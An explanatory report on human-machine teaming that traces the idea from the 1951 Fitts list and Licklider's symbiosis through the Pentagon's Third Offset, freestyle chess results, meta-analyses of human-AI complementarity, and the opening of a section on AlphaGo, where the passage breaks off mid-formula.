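# Human-machine teaming: the idea, its assumptions and its critics

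## What a human-machine team is meant to be, and where the idea came from

Human-machine teaming is a way of describing and designing the work that people do with computers, robots and artificial intelligence (AI). People who use the term describe the machine as a team member with its own share of the job, whereas older language described it as equipment that people operate. Armed forces took up the phrase around 2015, and engineers and companies also use it. Supporters say that people and machines are good at different things and can achieve more together than either could alone. Critics reply that talk of a team makes software sound like a colleague, hides the people who build and run it, and makes it less clear who decides and who is responsible for the result.

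The idea behind human-machine teaming is much older than the military's use of the phrase. Psychologists planning the future of American air traffic control worked on it in 1951, when the machines were radar sets and autopilots.

### The basic terms

An ambulance control room illustrates the differences between the main terms. A dispatcher takes emergency calls and uses a wall map to help decide which crew to send. The map is a tool, meaning that people use it for their own ends and it has no goals or duties of its own.

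Now the ambulance service buys software that works out which free crew could reach each address soonest. The dispatcher used to do this with the map, so this is automation, in which a machine carries out a task, or part of one, that people did before. If the software only ranks the crews and the dispatcher picks one, it is also a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts data or recommends actions while a person formally decides. With forty calls waiting, she may send whichever crew is at the top of the list, though the decision is still formally hers. She may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

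Autonomy is how far a machine can choose its actions without a person directing each one. Suppose the service changes a setting so that the software itself sends the crew and the dispatcher can only cancel. The software does the same calculation as before, but it now has more autonomy.

Agency is the capacity to act, and writers on teaming use the word in a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, an agent selects actions towards a goal. Software that diverts an ambulance to shorten the average wait has agency in this sense. In the strong sense, an agent also makes commitments and answers for them. A dispatcher who tells a caller that help is coming has made a promise, and she may have to explain herself at an inquest if no ambulance arrives. Software that sends the caller the same message is not held to account in this way.

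Human-machine teaming means describing or designing work with a machine as if the machine were a member of a team. Describing and designing are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other. A manager can introduce a dispatcher's ranking software to the staff as the newest member of the night shift without changing its code. An engineer can make the software warn the dispatcher whenever its travel times are doubtful, as a good teammate would, and never use the word "team". Evidence that the warnings help therefore doesn't show that the manager's description is right.

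### The Fitts list

The Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body, funded ten psychologists who began in 1950 to plan a research programme for air navigation and traffic control. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). The group wanted a general rule for dividing responsibility between people and machines, and started from what each did better at the time. Later researchers named this comparison the Fitts list.

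| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
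| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who applied the list literally to the ambulance service would have the software handle travel times and leave the dispatcher to judge whether a confused caller is drunk or having a stroke. Fitts's group limited the comparison to "present-day machines", and several entries are now out of date. De Winter and Dodou (2011) pointed out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that machine learning had already given computers a form of inductive reasoning.

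The pages around the list have aged better. Fitts and colleagues wrote, "We believe that men, on the whole, are poor monitors," and urged great caution about any design in which an operator watches a complex automatic machine and takes over when it fails. They suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead. They expected a pilot who relied on the autopilot to lose some skill in manual flying. They also pointed out that automatic equipment needs people to maintain, calibrate and check it, and that these people's mistakes can have the same consequences as an operator's.

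The phrase "man-machine team" appears two pages after the list. It refers to the entire traffic-control system, including pilots, ground controllers and their equipment. Later writers on teaming tend to have a much smaller group in mind, a single operator with a single machine.

Objections to the list began early. De Winter and Dodou report that Fitts, its own editor, called the attempt "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. A year later, Nehemiah Jordan argued that anyone who measures people and machines on the same scale will end up designing the people out, because engineers can always build a better machine for a task they can describe exactly. In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked the assumption that people and computers have fixed strengths. They argued that giving a task to a machine also changes the tasks left to people. The dispatcher with the ranking software, for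 example, now has to check the rankings, which is the kind of monitoring that Fitts's group thought people do badly. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how automated systems could become effective "team players" instead of asking who does what.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list because, in their view, it captures the main regularity in the history of automation, which is that designers automate what machines do better and leave the rest to people. They add that theories of partnership and team play give engineers no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function, and that researchers can hardly test these theories. The second complaint is serious for teaming, because no result could refute the advice to "work as a team" unless somebody first says what a team requires.

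### Licklider's symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a closer relation between people and computers than a division of tasks. He took his model from biology. The fig tree cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect, whose larva feeds inside the tree's ovary, cannot eat without the tree. This is an extreme case of interdependence, in which each party's work depends on what the other does.

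Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In the first, which he called "mechanically extended man" after an earlier writer, the operator supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine extends the operator's arm or eye. In the second, engineers try to build a fully automatic system, fail, and leave operators to do the tasks that proved infeasible to automate. Licklider observed that these operators are there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

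His evidence for a better arrangement was a record of his own working hours from the spring and summer of 1957, though he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into a comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. His choice of problems had also depended embarrassingly often on how much clerical work they involved. The record suggested to him that computers could take over the searching, calculating and plotting, and so leave him freer to choose.

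In Licklider's scheme, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. Computers turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. They may also attempt some diagnosis and pattern-matching, in a secondary role. Licklider compared the computer to a colleague, but the comparison was about speed, and he did not claim that the computer would have obligations to anyone. He wanted an exchange as quick as a conversation with a colleague "whose competence supplements your own". With the machines of 1960, a commander who wanted help directing a battle would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer and get a long sheet of numbers the following week, after the battle was over.

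Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone might do much thinking of military significance by 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or 500. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". Later advocates of teaming often present human leadership as part of what a team is, whereas Licklider was predicting that people would lead for a time, and he did not know how long.

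### What a team player has to do

Neither Fitts nor Licklider spelled out what it would take for a machine to belong to a team. The best-known attempt to do so is *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), which the US Army Research Laboratory partly funded. It starts by defining joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other, and names four requirements for it.

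- The participants enter into a Basic Compact, an agreement, often unspoken, to work together towards shared goals and to prevent breakdowns in coordination.
- They are mutually predictable, so that each can plan around what the others will do.
- They are mutually directable, so that each can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
- They maintain common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and that let them understand each other's messages.

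The compact places the heaviest obligations on its parties. They have to give up some of their own short-term goals, repair misunderstandings when they detect them, and tell the others before they drop out. A dispatcher who leaves her desk mid-shift without telling anyone has broken the compact. Common ground also needs constant upkeep. At an Army exercise that the group observed, a critical event appeared on the display that the whole staff shared. The brigade commander called one of his staff to make sure the man had seen it, because he couldn't tell from the display.

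From these requirements Klein and colleagues derived ten challenges for an artificial agent. It must fulfil a Basic Compact, model the other members' intentions and actions, be predictable, and be directable. It must make its status and intentions obvious, interpret others' signals, and be able to negotiate goals. Planning technology must support collaboration, agents must help manage attention, and every member must help limit the effort of coordinating.

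Their example for attention comes from aviation. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, an autopilot can compensate without alerting the crew, whereas a human co-pilot would mention the ice. The pilots find out when the autopilot is close to the limit of what it can correct, so they take over when the aircraft is already hard to control. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound either so early that it is a nuisance or too late to be useful. The challenges can also conflict. A system that adapts to its operator's style becomes harder for that operator to predict, and the operator may then be less willing to adapt in return.

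Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compacts that people make. They imagined that some agents might eventually be team members in the way that a young child or a novice can be. Present AI systems converse far more fluently than anything available in 2004, so the old verdict on how well machines interpret signals or discuss goals needs fresh tests. Fluency matters less to the compact itself. Engineers can build and measure predictability and directability, which require only weak agency. Accepting a joint goal, and owing the others a warning before abandoning it, require strong agency.

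Later writers on design mostly adopted the parts that engineers can build. A National Academies chapter on automation identified mutual predictability, common ground and the ability to redirect one another. In *Quenching Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, MITRE, a not-for-profit research organisation that works for the US government, made common ground a theme for designers to investigate. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, described machines that would function "less like tools and more like teammates" and put interdependence at the centre of the design. An engineer using this approach asks what the dispatcher needs from the software at each step and what the software needs from her, then designs their interaction to meet those needs.

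### The Third Offset and after

The phrase "human-machine teaming" reached a wide public through the Pentagon's third offset strategy, which dates from late 2014. An offset strategy is a plan to make up for a rival's strengths, such as larger numbers, with a technical advantage. American planners count nuclear weapons as the first and precision-guided weapons as the second. MITRE's overview, *Third Offset Strategy*, lists robotics, autonomy and big data among the programme's early targets.

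Its chief advocate was Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense. In January 2015 he and Jean-Paul Palomeros, the NATO commander in charge of transformation, presented the strategy to an audience in Washington (Work and Palomeros, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, 2015). That September, Work said in a London speech that the strategy would rest on "human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming" (Defense News, *Human-Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy*, 2015). In a November speech at a forum in California, he called this the "big idea", Inside Defense reported. *Centaur Army* (Freedberg, 2015) reports that he used the term "human-machine teaming" there and links it to the "centaur" of chess, a human-machine pairing in which the human leads. *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (Scharre, 2015), a note written after the same speech,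 gives "centaur warfighting" as another name for the idea.

Work's programme had five parts. In the version that appears in Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset Foster Innovation*, they are:

- learning machines
- human-machine collaboration
- assisted human operations, such as exoskeletons and wearable devices
- "man-unmanned combat teaming"
- better autonomous weapons

According to NDU Press (2016), Work drew the list from two studies from 2015: a Defense Science Board study on autonomy and a long-range research and development plan.

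Collaboration and combat teaming are separate items here and cover different work. MITRE describes collaboration as the ways machines can help people make decisions. The dispatcher's ranking software is an example, and so are the "human-machine battle networks" that Work was promoting by September 2016, when *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016) reported his plans for faster command decisions. Manned-unmanned teaming pairs people with uncrewed vehicles. A civilian example would be an ambulance crew that sends a drone ahead with a defibrillator.

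If a drone crashes, its crew will usually know, but a dispatcher whose software ranks ambulances badly may never learn that a nearer one was free, because a bad ranking looks exactly like a good one. Evidence that soldiers work well with drones is therefore little help in deciding whether officers should rely on software that recommends a course of action, although people use the word "teaming" for both.

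Work sometimes described the Third Offset as a conjecture. In remarks that appeared in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he said it "basically hypothesizes" that advances in AI and autonomy will lead to a new era of collaboration and combat teaming. The vocabulary spread well before anyone had settled whether the hypothesis was right. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a concept note, JCN 1/18, on human-machine teaming, and the Australian officer Mick Ryan wrote a 2018 report on the subject for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell called their 2021 study for the Australian Army *From Tools to Teammates*, and Yossi Sariel, an Israeli intelligence officer, titled his book *The Human-Machine Team*.

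Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) give a more exact definition in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit. They keep a modified form of Work's distinction, in which collaboration improves mental tasks, above all decisions, and teaming covers a wider range of complex tasks in physical space, while advanced systems mix the two. They define a human-machine team by a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, an operator sends a drone into contested airspace under rules that limit what it does. The drone classifies targets without direct intervention, and its output changes what the operator does next. Artillery is a tool by this test, because the gun produces no information or behaviour of its own for the gunner to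 take into account.

This definition is easier to meet than the Basic Compact. A driver and a satellite navigator meet it, since the driver's turns and the route affect each other. The ambulance software meets it too. The definition does identify a real class of machines, those whose output an operator cannot fully predict. But a machine can meet it without any commitment to anyone, so a reader who assumes the ordinary meaning of "team" will overestimate what is being claimed.

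Kaushal and colleagues also distinguish teaming from full autonomy, in which a system makes its decisions without human involvement after design and launch. They prefer teams because, much as Fitts argued, people and machines have different strengths. People are better at creative exploration and tasks that depend on context, while machines are better at handling huge volumes of data and at speed, precision and repetition, so a combination can outperform either alone. When a person and a machine together do better than the better of the two alone, the result is called complementarity. Kaushal and colleagues based their guide on three expert workshops, a literature review and consultations, so their claims reflect what informed people expect, not measurements of how actual teams perform.

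They also have a strategic motive. They think Western armies can no longer count on a lasting lead over China in AI itself, and will have to gain their advantage from how they combine machines with people they trust to improvise. This makes the quality of the human contribution very important. Yet they advise armed forces to delegate tasks to machines "as much as possible" and to move people to the edges of what the machines can do. Licklider had described almost that arrangement, in which operators did what nobody could automate, and said it was not symbiosis. The guide also treats teaming as a step towards greater autonomy, which is close to Licklider's view of the partnership as a stage. It warns that fewer operators need not mean smaller forces, because keeping the machines running could create new jobs in repair and supply.

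### Five assumptions

Five assumptions recur in this literature. The list is this report's own. None of the authors presents the assumptions as a list, and several authors would reject one or more of them.

1. The machine is a member of the team. For this to be more than a manner of speaking, "member" has to explain something about the work that "tool" or "automation" would miss.

2. The pair beats either alone. An experimenter can test this with a score, provided that the study also measures the machine working by itself. A trial that compares dispatchers who have the software with dispatchers who lack it cannot show whether the software would have done better with no dispatcher at all.

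3. The team is the operator plus the machine. In the control room this leaves out the people who keep the road data current, and the engineer who decided how heavily a short journey should count against a better-equipped crew. Theirs is hidden labour, the work of designers, data labellers, engineers and maintainers that drops out of view when the machine gets the credit for a result.

4. The human leads. The opposite of a centaur is a minotaur, a pairing in which the machine directs the humans. An organisation can turn one into the other without touching the software. If the ambulance service disciplines dispatchers who cancel too many recommendations, the ranking becomes an order.

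5. Trust and accountability carry over from human teams. People trust a colleague partly because the colleague can make a promise and will suffer for breaking it. Software is in no such position, so a dispatcher's trust in it has to rest on its record and on the people behind it, and when a patient dies somebody has to establish which of those people must answer.

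## Chess: the claim that a human with a machine beats either alone

Advocates of teaming often cite the story of a 2005 chess tournament to support the claim of complementarity, that a human and a machine together beat either alone. Chess is well suited to testing this claim because people, computers and mixed teams can all play under the same rules, and every game ends in a result. The later record supports the claim less well, because the human contribution shrank as the software improved.

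### Advanced Chess and the 2005 tournament

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, narrowly beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that computers were good at the parts of chess where people were weak, and vice versa, so he wondered what would happen if the two played as partners. In 1998, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match of what he called Advanced Chess. Each player had a PC running the chess software of his choice and a database of a few million games.

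Kasparov and Topalov drew 3–3 when both used computers, a month after Kasparov had won 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. He said this was because the software had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match suggests that computers can close the gap between two unequal players, but it could not test whether a human with a computer beats either alone, because neither man faced a computer playing by itself.

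The first "freestyle" tournament, which ran on the Playchess website in May and June 2005, included computers playing by themselves. Entrants could use any help they liked, including grandmasters, books and chess engines (programs that choose moves). According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), 43 entrants started the main event. They included two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer in Abu Dhabi whose developers sponsored the tournament, and grandmasters using engines. An anonymous entry called ZackS scored 6.5 points out of 8, a point ahead of everyone else. In the final, ZackS beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a strong colleague and computers, by 2.5 to 1.5.

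ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave their US ratings as 1685 and 1398 and put some of their opponents 1,000 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, an unaided player rated that far below an opponent would be expected to score less than one per cent of the available points. Some people suspected Kasparov of secretly advising them, which he denied.

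The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each man then analysed different lines of play, and they compared the promising ones across engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain positions, and Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the site. In the third game of the final, they steered Dobrov into an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of such games. At move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first, because they thought another would force Dobrov to misplace his queen. They won that game and drew the other three.

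Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that this combination also beat a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

One team in one tournament is weak evidence for this conclusion, especially as one game decided the final. Nobody had the two amateurs play again with a worse process, or entered their engines without them, so the result doesn't show how much the process contributed, as opposed to opening preparation, knowledge of engines or luck. The comparison with computers alone was weak too. One Hydra, with 16 processors and no human involvement, scored 3.5 out of 8. The other had 32 processors and some human help and scored 4, but its developers had installed it two days before the event and had not fully tested it.

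Calling the winners "weak" is also misleading, because their ratings measured how well they played without computers, while the tournament rewarded skill in using them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players across conventional, centaur and engine tournaments and found that the ability to play well with an engine was unrelated or even negatively related to traditional chess ability. ZackS was also two people rather than one, and they divided the analysis and checked each other's work, so some of the benefit may have come from ordinary human teamwork.

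### Kasparov's Law in military writing

People retelling the story tended to drop these qualifications. In *How To Become A Centaur*, Case (2018) used the 2005 event to claim, in the present tense, that a human-AI centaur beats a computer playing alone. Case also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. But a result about that average gives no reason to expect that a person can improve on an engine at chess.

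Military writers drew practical advice from the tournament. In *Weak Human, Strong Force*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) called Kasparov's conclusion "Kasparov's Law" and applied it to command, training and recruitment. They argued that future wars will go to the force that best uses algorithms to augment human decisions, rather than the one with the most computing power or the best tactical training. They wanted entrance exams to test whether recruits can interpret data and understand machine logic, and the services to reward people for taking AI courses. Kasparov's reprint of the article shows that he posted its sentence about future conflicts with the comment "Bingo".

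Much of this advice is sensible regardless of what happened in 2005. Phillips-Levine and colleagues do not take "weak" to mean untrained, and they recognise that people can trust a machine too little or too much. One of their examples is a system on the F-16 fighter that takes over the controls to stop the aircraft flying into the ground. Early versions pulled up when there was no danger, so many pilots switched the system off, and some kept distrusting it after it had become reliable. For intelligence work, they recommend more human scrutiny. If software infers from refinery closures and delayed tankers that a country is preparing economic blackmail, an analyst needs to know which delays it counted and how unusual they were.

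The article also recommends that the military remove operators from work involving AI if they keep overriding it "without cause." This fits poorly with the idea of a human-led centaur, because an operator who can lose the job for disagreeing has a reason to agree even when the machine looks wrong. The advice could still be right in a fast aerial fight, where, according to the article, people have no time to second-guess the machine. But the chess result doesn't support it, because ZackS won partly by disagreeing with their engines.

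Phillips-Levine and colleagues were writing in 2022, 17 years after the tournament. They did not discuss what had happened to centaurs in chess in those years, although their law depends on it.

### Whether a human still improves an engine

The organisers held eight of these freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and human help still made some difference. Nickel reported in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the Hydra team won the second event. Vasik Rajlich, an International Master who had written the engine Rybka, came second playing together with it, and Rybka playing unassisted came third. The games had been faster than in 2005, and Nickel expected the organisers to lengthen them again so that people could play "a more constructive role". How much people contributed thus depended partly on how much time they had.

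In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first among 112 entrants in the qualifier for the sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but it came only sixth in the final. Rajlich and his wife Iweta, both International Masters, won the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Rajlich had also won the third tournament. His victories support the idea that a person could still help an engine, but he had written one of the best engines in the world, so they are poor evidence that a weak human could do the same.

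In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later and stronger engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the quality of moves in 850 freestyle performances and about the same number by computers alone from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle entrants supplied 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move, where an even split would have given them about 50. On two measures of average error size, they fell slightly short of an even share. The freestyle group also included engines that played unaided, so it is an imperfect sample of centaurs.

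Evidence from after 2008 is less direct. It comes mostly from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. Decisive results were once common there. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article by a veteran player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, and that its author won a North American event with nine more as late as 1996. The 34th world championship final began in December 2024. By the time of Tani's (2026) update to the federation, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 54 per cent of the final's games had finished, and all of them were draws.

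If human judgement still added much to a top engine, the best correspondence players should sometimes beat each other, since they have plenty of time to use it. The draws don't prove that people add nothing, because engines now defend so well that even a real improvement in a player's moves may not be enough to win. Engine-only contests are also prone to draws, and a chess column in The Spectator Australia describes how one championship starts its games from unbalanced positions to avoid a string of them. The correspondence games also don't set a centaur against an engine playing alone, so they can't establish the year human help stopped mattering. The best evidence that people improved on the strongest engines dates from 2005 to 2008, and by the 2020s any remaining improvement had become too small to show up in results at the top of the correspondence game.

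### When an override helps

A short calculation explains why the human contribution shrank. Suppose a player follows her engine's advice except when she overrides it. Let *g* be the gain from a right override and *l* the loss from a wrong one, both in expected points, and let *p* be the share of her overrides that are right. The average override is then worth

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

A player gains on average by overriding the machine only when *p*, the probability that her override is right, is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain from a right override and *l* is the loss from a wrong one. If the gain and loss are equal, she has to be right more than half the time. If the loss is three times the gain, she has to be right more than three quarters of the time.

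As the engine improves, the condition becomes harder to meet even if the player's skill stays the same. A player might, for example, notice 80 per cent of the engine's bad moves and replace them with better ones, but also mistake 10 per cent of its good moves for bad ones and replace them with worse ones. The table shows the results for such a player over 1,000 positions.

| | Engine errs in 1 position in 5 | Engine errs in 1 position in 50 |
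|---|---|---|
| Bad engine moves | 200 | 20 |
| Right overrides | 160 | 16 |
| Good engine moves | 800 | 980 |
| Wrong overrides | 80 | 98 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 67% | 14% |

If a correction gains as much as a blunder loses, the player helps the weaker engine and harms the stronger one. To break even with the stronger engine, she would have to cut her false alarms from 10 per cent of good moves to about 1.6 per cent. She is also likely to gain less from a correction than she loses from a blunder, because a strong engine's remaining mistakes tend to be small, while a human blunder loses as much as ever. If a correction gains 0.05 of a point and a blunder loses 0.45, more than 90 per cent of her overrides have to be right for her to improve the result.

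In other work, a person's overrides can be worth having even if most of them are mistakes. Suppose an ambulance dispatcher sends a spare crew to a caller whom the software has ranked as low priority. If she is wrong, the crew wastes twenty minutes, but if she is right, she may save a life. Far fewer than half of her overrides then need to be right for them to be worthwhile. So showing that most overrides are wrong doesn't settle whether people should keep the power to make them.

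The formula also leaves out anything a person contributes without contradicting the machine. Cramton and Stephen chose their openings, studied their opponents and decided which lines the engines should examine. A person might still be useful in these ways when they can no longer correct individual moves.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated choosing when to override. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, and its score was its average result, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

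When the partners were almost equal, a managed team outscored either one alone. Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35, and choosing between them at random gave a score in between. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored about 0.50. With a manager that had no instruction in chess but had learned from game results which partner to trust in which positions, the team scored higher, at 0.54.

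Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions and kept Maia the same. The gain shrank with the first upgrade, and with the two stronger versions neither manager improved on Leela alone. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate the opponent's replies, still found considerable room for improvement in the most unequal teams. It rarely chose Maia, which suggests that a few important moves accounted for the benefit. In this simulation, the weaker player could still help, but neither realistic manager could tell when. Maia is only a stand-in for a person, since it doesn't plan ahead or study its partner's habits as the freestyle players did.

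### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test of complementarity outside chess that uses experiments from before generative AI became widespread. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments yielded 370 effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation, which lets researchers compare, for example, accuracy in one study with error rates in another.

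On average, combinations of a person and an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. So the AI usually helped the people, but on the measures the researchers chose, using only the stronger of the two would have been better on average.

The result depended heavily on which of them was stronger. Where people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better alone, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate the difference:

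| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the override calculation. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the result depended on how well people chose between their own answer and the machine's.

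The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did 0.19 better, but this estimate came from only 34 effect sizes, and the true figure could be zero. Showing people the AI's explanation for its answer or its stated confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether that helps.

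Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their earlier study for generative AI. They drew on 420 papers, almost none of which had appeared in the earlier study, and the averages were much the same.

| Combination compared with | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
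| Better of human and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The first row for 2026 is based on 1,955 effect sizes and the second on only 171. Roughly ten out of eleven comparisons came from experiments with no reported result for the AI alone, so they cannot be used to test complementarity.

The 2026 study did find better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. The Fitts list recommended this kind of division in 1951. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

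For the 2026 study, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so an error in the pipeline could have affected the totals. The negative result is still fairly robust, because removing the outlying experiments reduced the shortfall only from 0.35 to 0.20. The study also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so its average may not describe the newest models.

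Both meta-analyses set a demanding standard by comparing the combination with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher. Someone designing a system may not know in advance which will do better. When the two are close, the higher score is partly luck, which makes the combination look somewhat worse than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that law, ethics or safety may rule out using the AI alone. In that case the relevant comparison is with people alone, and it favours the combination.

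### What chess leaves out

Military interest in games as models of command is older than freestyle chess. *The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis* (Elkus, 2015) describes how Cold War researchers who wanted to understand how leaders would decide in a crisis with the Soviet Union often turned to games, because they could not study such a crisis directly. Chess also resembles an old picture of strategy, in which a general looks down on a map and orders pieces around it.

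Chess players can see the entire board, but a commander sees only what sensors and reports provide, and an enemy can tamper with both. In the refinery example, the hostile country could delay a few tankers to mislead the software. Unlike a chess player, an analyst may know a relevant fact that the machine lacks, such as a strike at the port, and so have a reason to override its conclusion. Missing information can therefore make human judgement more valuable, but it does not guarantee people a role. Kasparov contrasted chess with poker, where players hide their cards and bluff, and noted in 2010 that poker programs were already getting better against strong human players.

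Chess players also agree on what counts as winning. In an ambulance service, one manager may want the shortest average wait while another wants nobody in a remote village to wait more than half an hour. The software can be excellent at the first goal and poor at the second, so nobody can say whether the dispatcher or the software is better alone until the managers choose between the two goals. Military staffs face the same difficulty when they weigh holding a town against the lives that would be lost. The meta-analyses could include only work that somebody had already found a way to score.

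Finally, chess players learn quickly whether their judgement was good. Stephen could test his ideas in thousands of engine games, see the results and adjust. A dispatcher who overrides the software sees what happened to the patient, but not what would have happened had she accepted the recommendation. Without that comparison, neither she nor her managers can easily estimate how often her overrides are right, which they need to know for the calculation. Army staffs can rehearse decisions in exercises, but the designers must decide in advance how the enemy behaves and which outcomes count as success.

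## AlphaGo: the people behind the machine's win

Entrants in freestyle chess chose their moves with an engine's help, but the Go program AlphaGo chose its moves without human help when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) lists the victory among the demonstrations behind the excitement about AI.

The sociologist Anthony King thinks it is a mistake to credit the program with the win. In his 2025 book on AI and war, he argues that such results come from many people's joint work, and that talk of human-machine teams leaves those people out. If he is right, most of the team is missing from the third assumption behind teaming, which is that the team consists of the operator and the machine.

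### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 361 points. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible positions at roughly a 1 followed by 172 zeros, so no computer can check every line of play. DeepMind, the Google-owned London company that built AlphaGo, dealt with this in four steps.

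1. The engineers trained a policy network on games between skilled human players. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the output fits the examples. For any position, this network gave each legal move a probability, in effect an estimate of how likely a skilled person was to play it.
2. They improved the network by self-play. It played against earlier versions of itself, and the training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The aim was now to win, rather than to imitate people.
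3. They used positions from self-play to train a value network, which estimated who would win from a given position.
4. During a match, AlphaGo combined what the networks had learned in a tree search. It simulated many possible continuations, concentrated on the promising ones, and played the move it had tried most often.

At each point in a simulation, the program followed the move with the highest score, which was roughly

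*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

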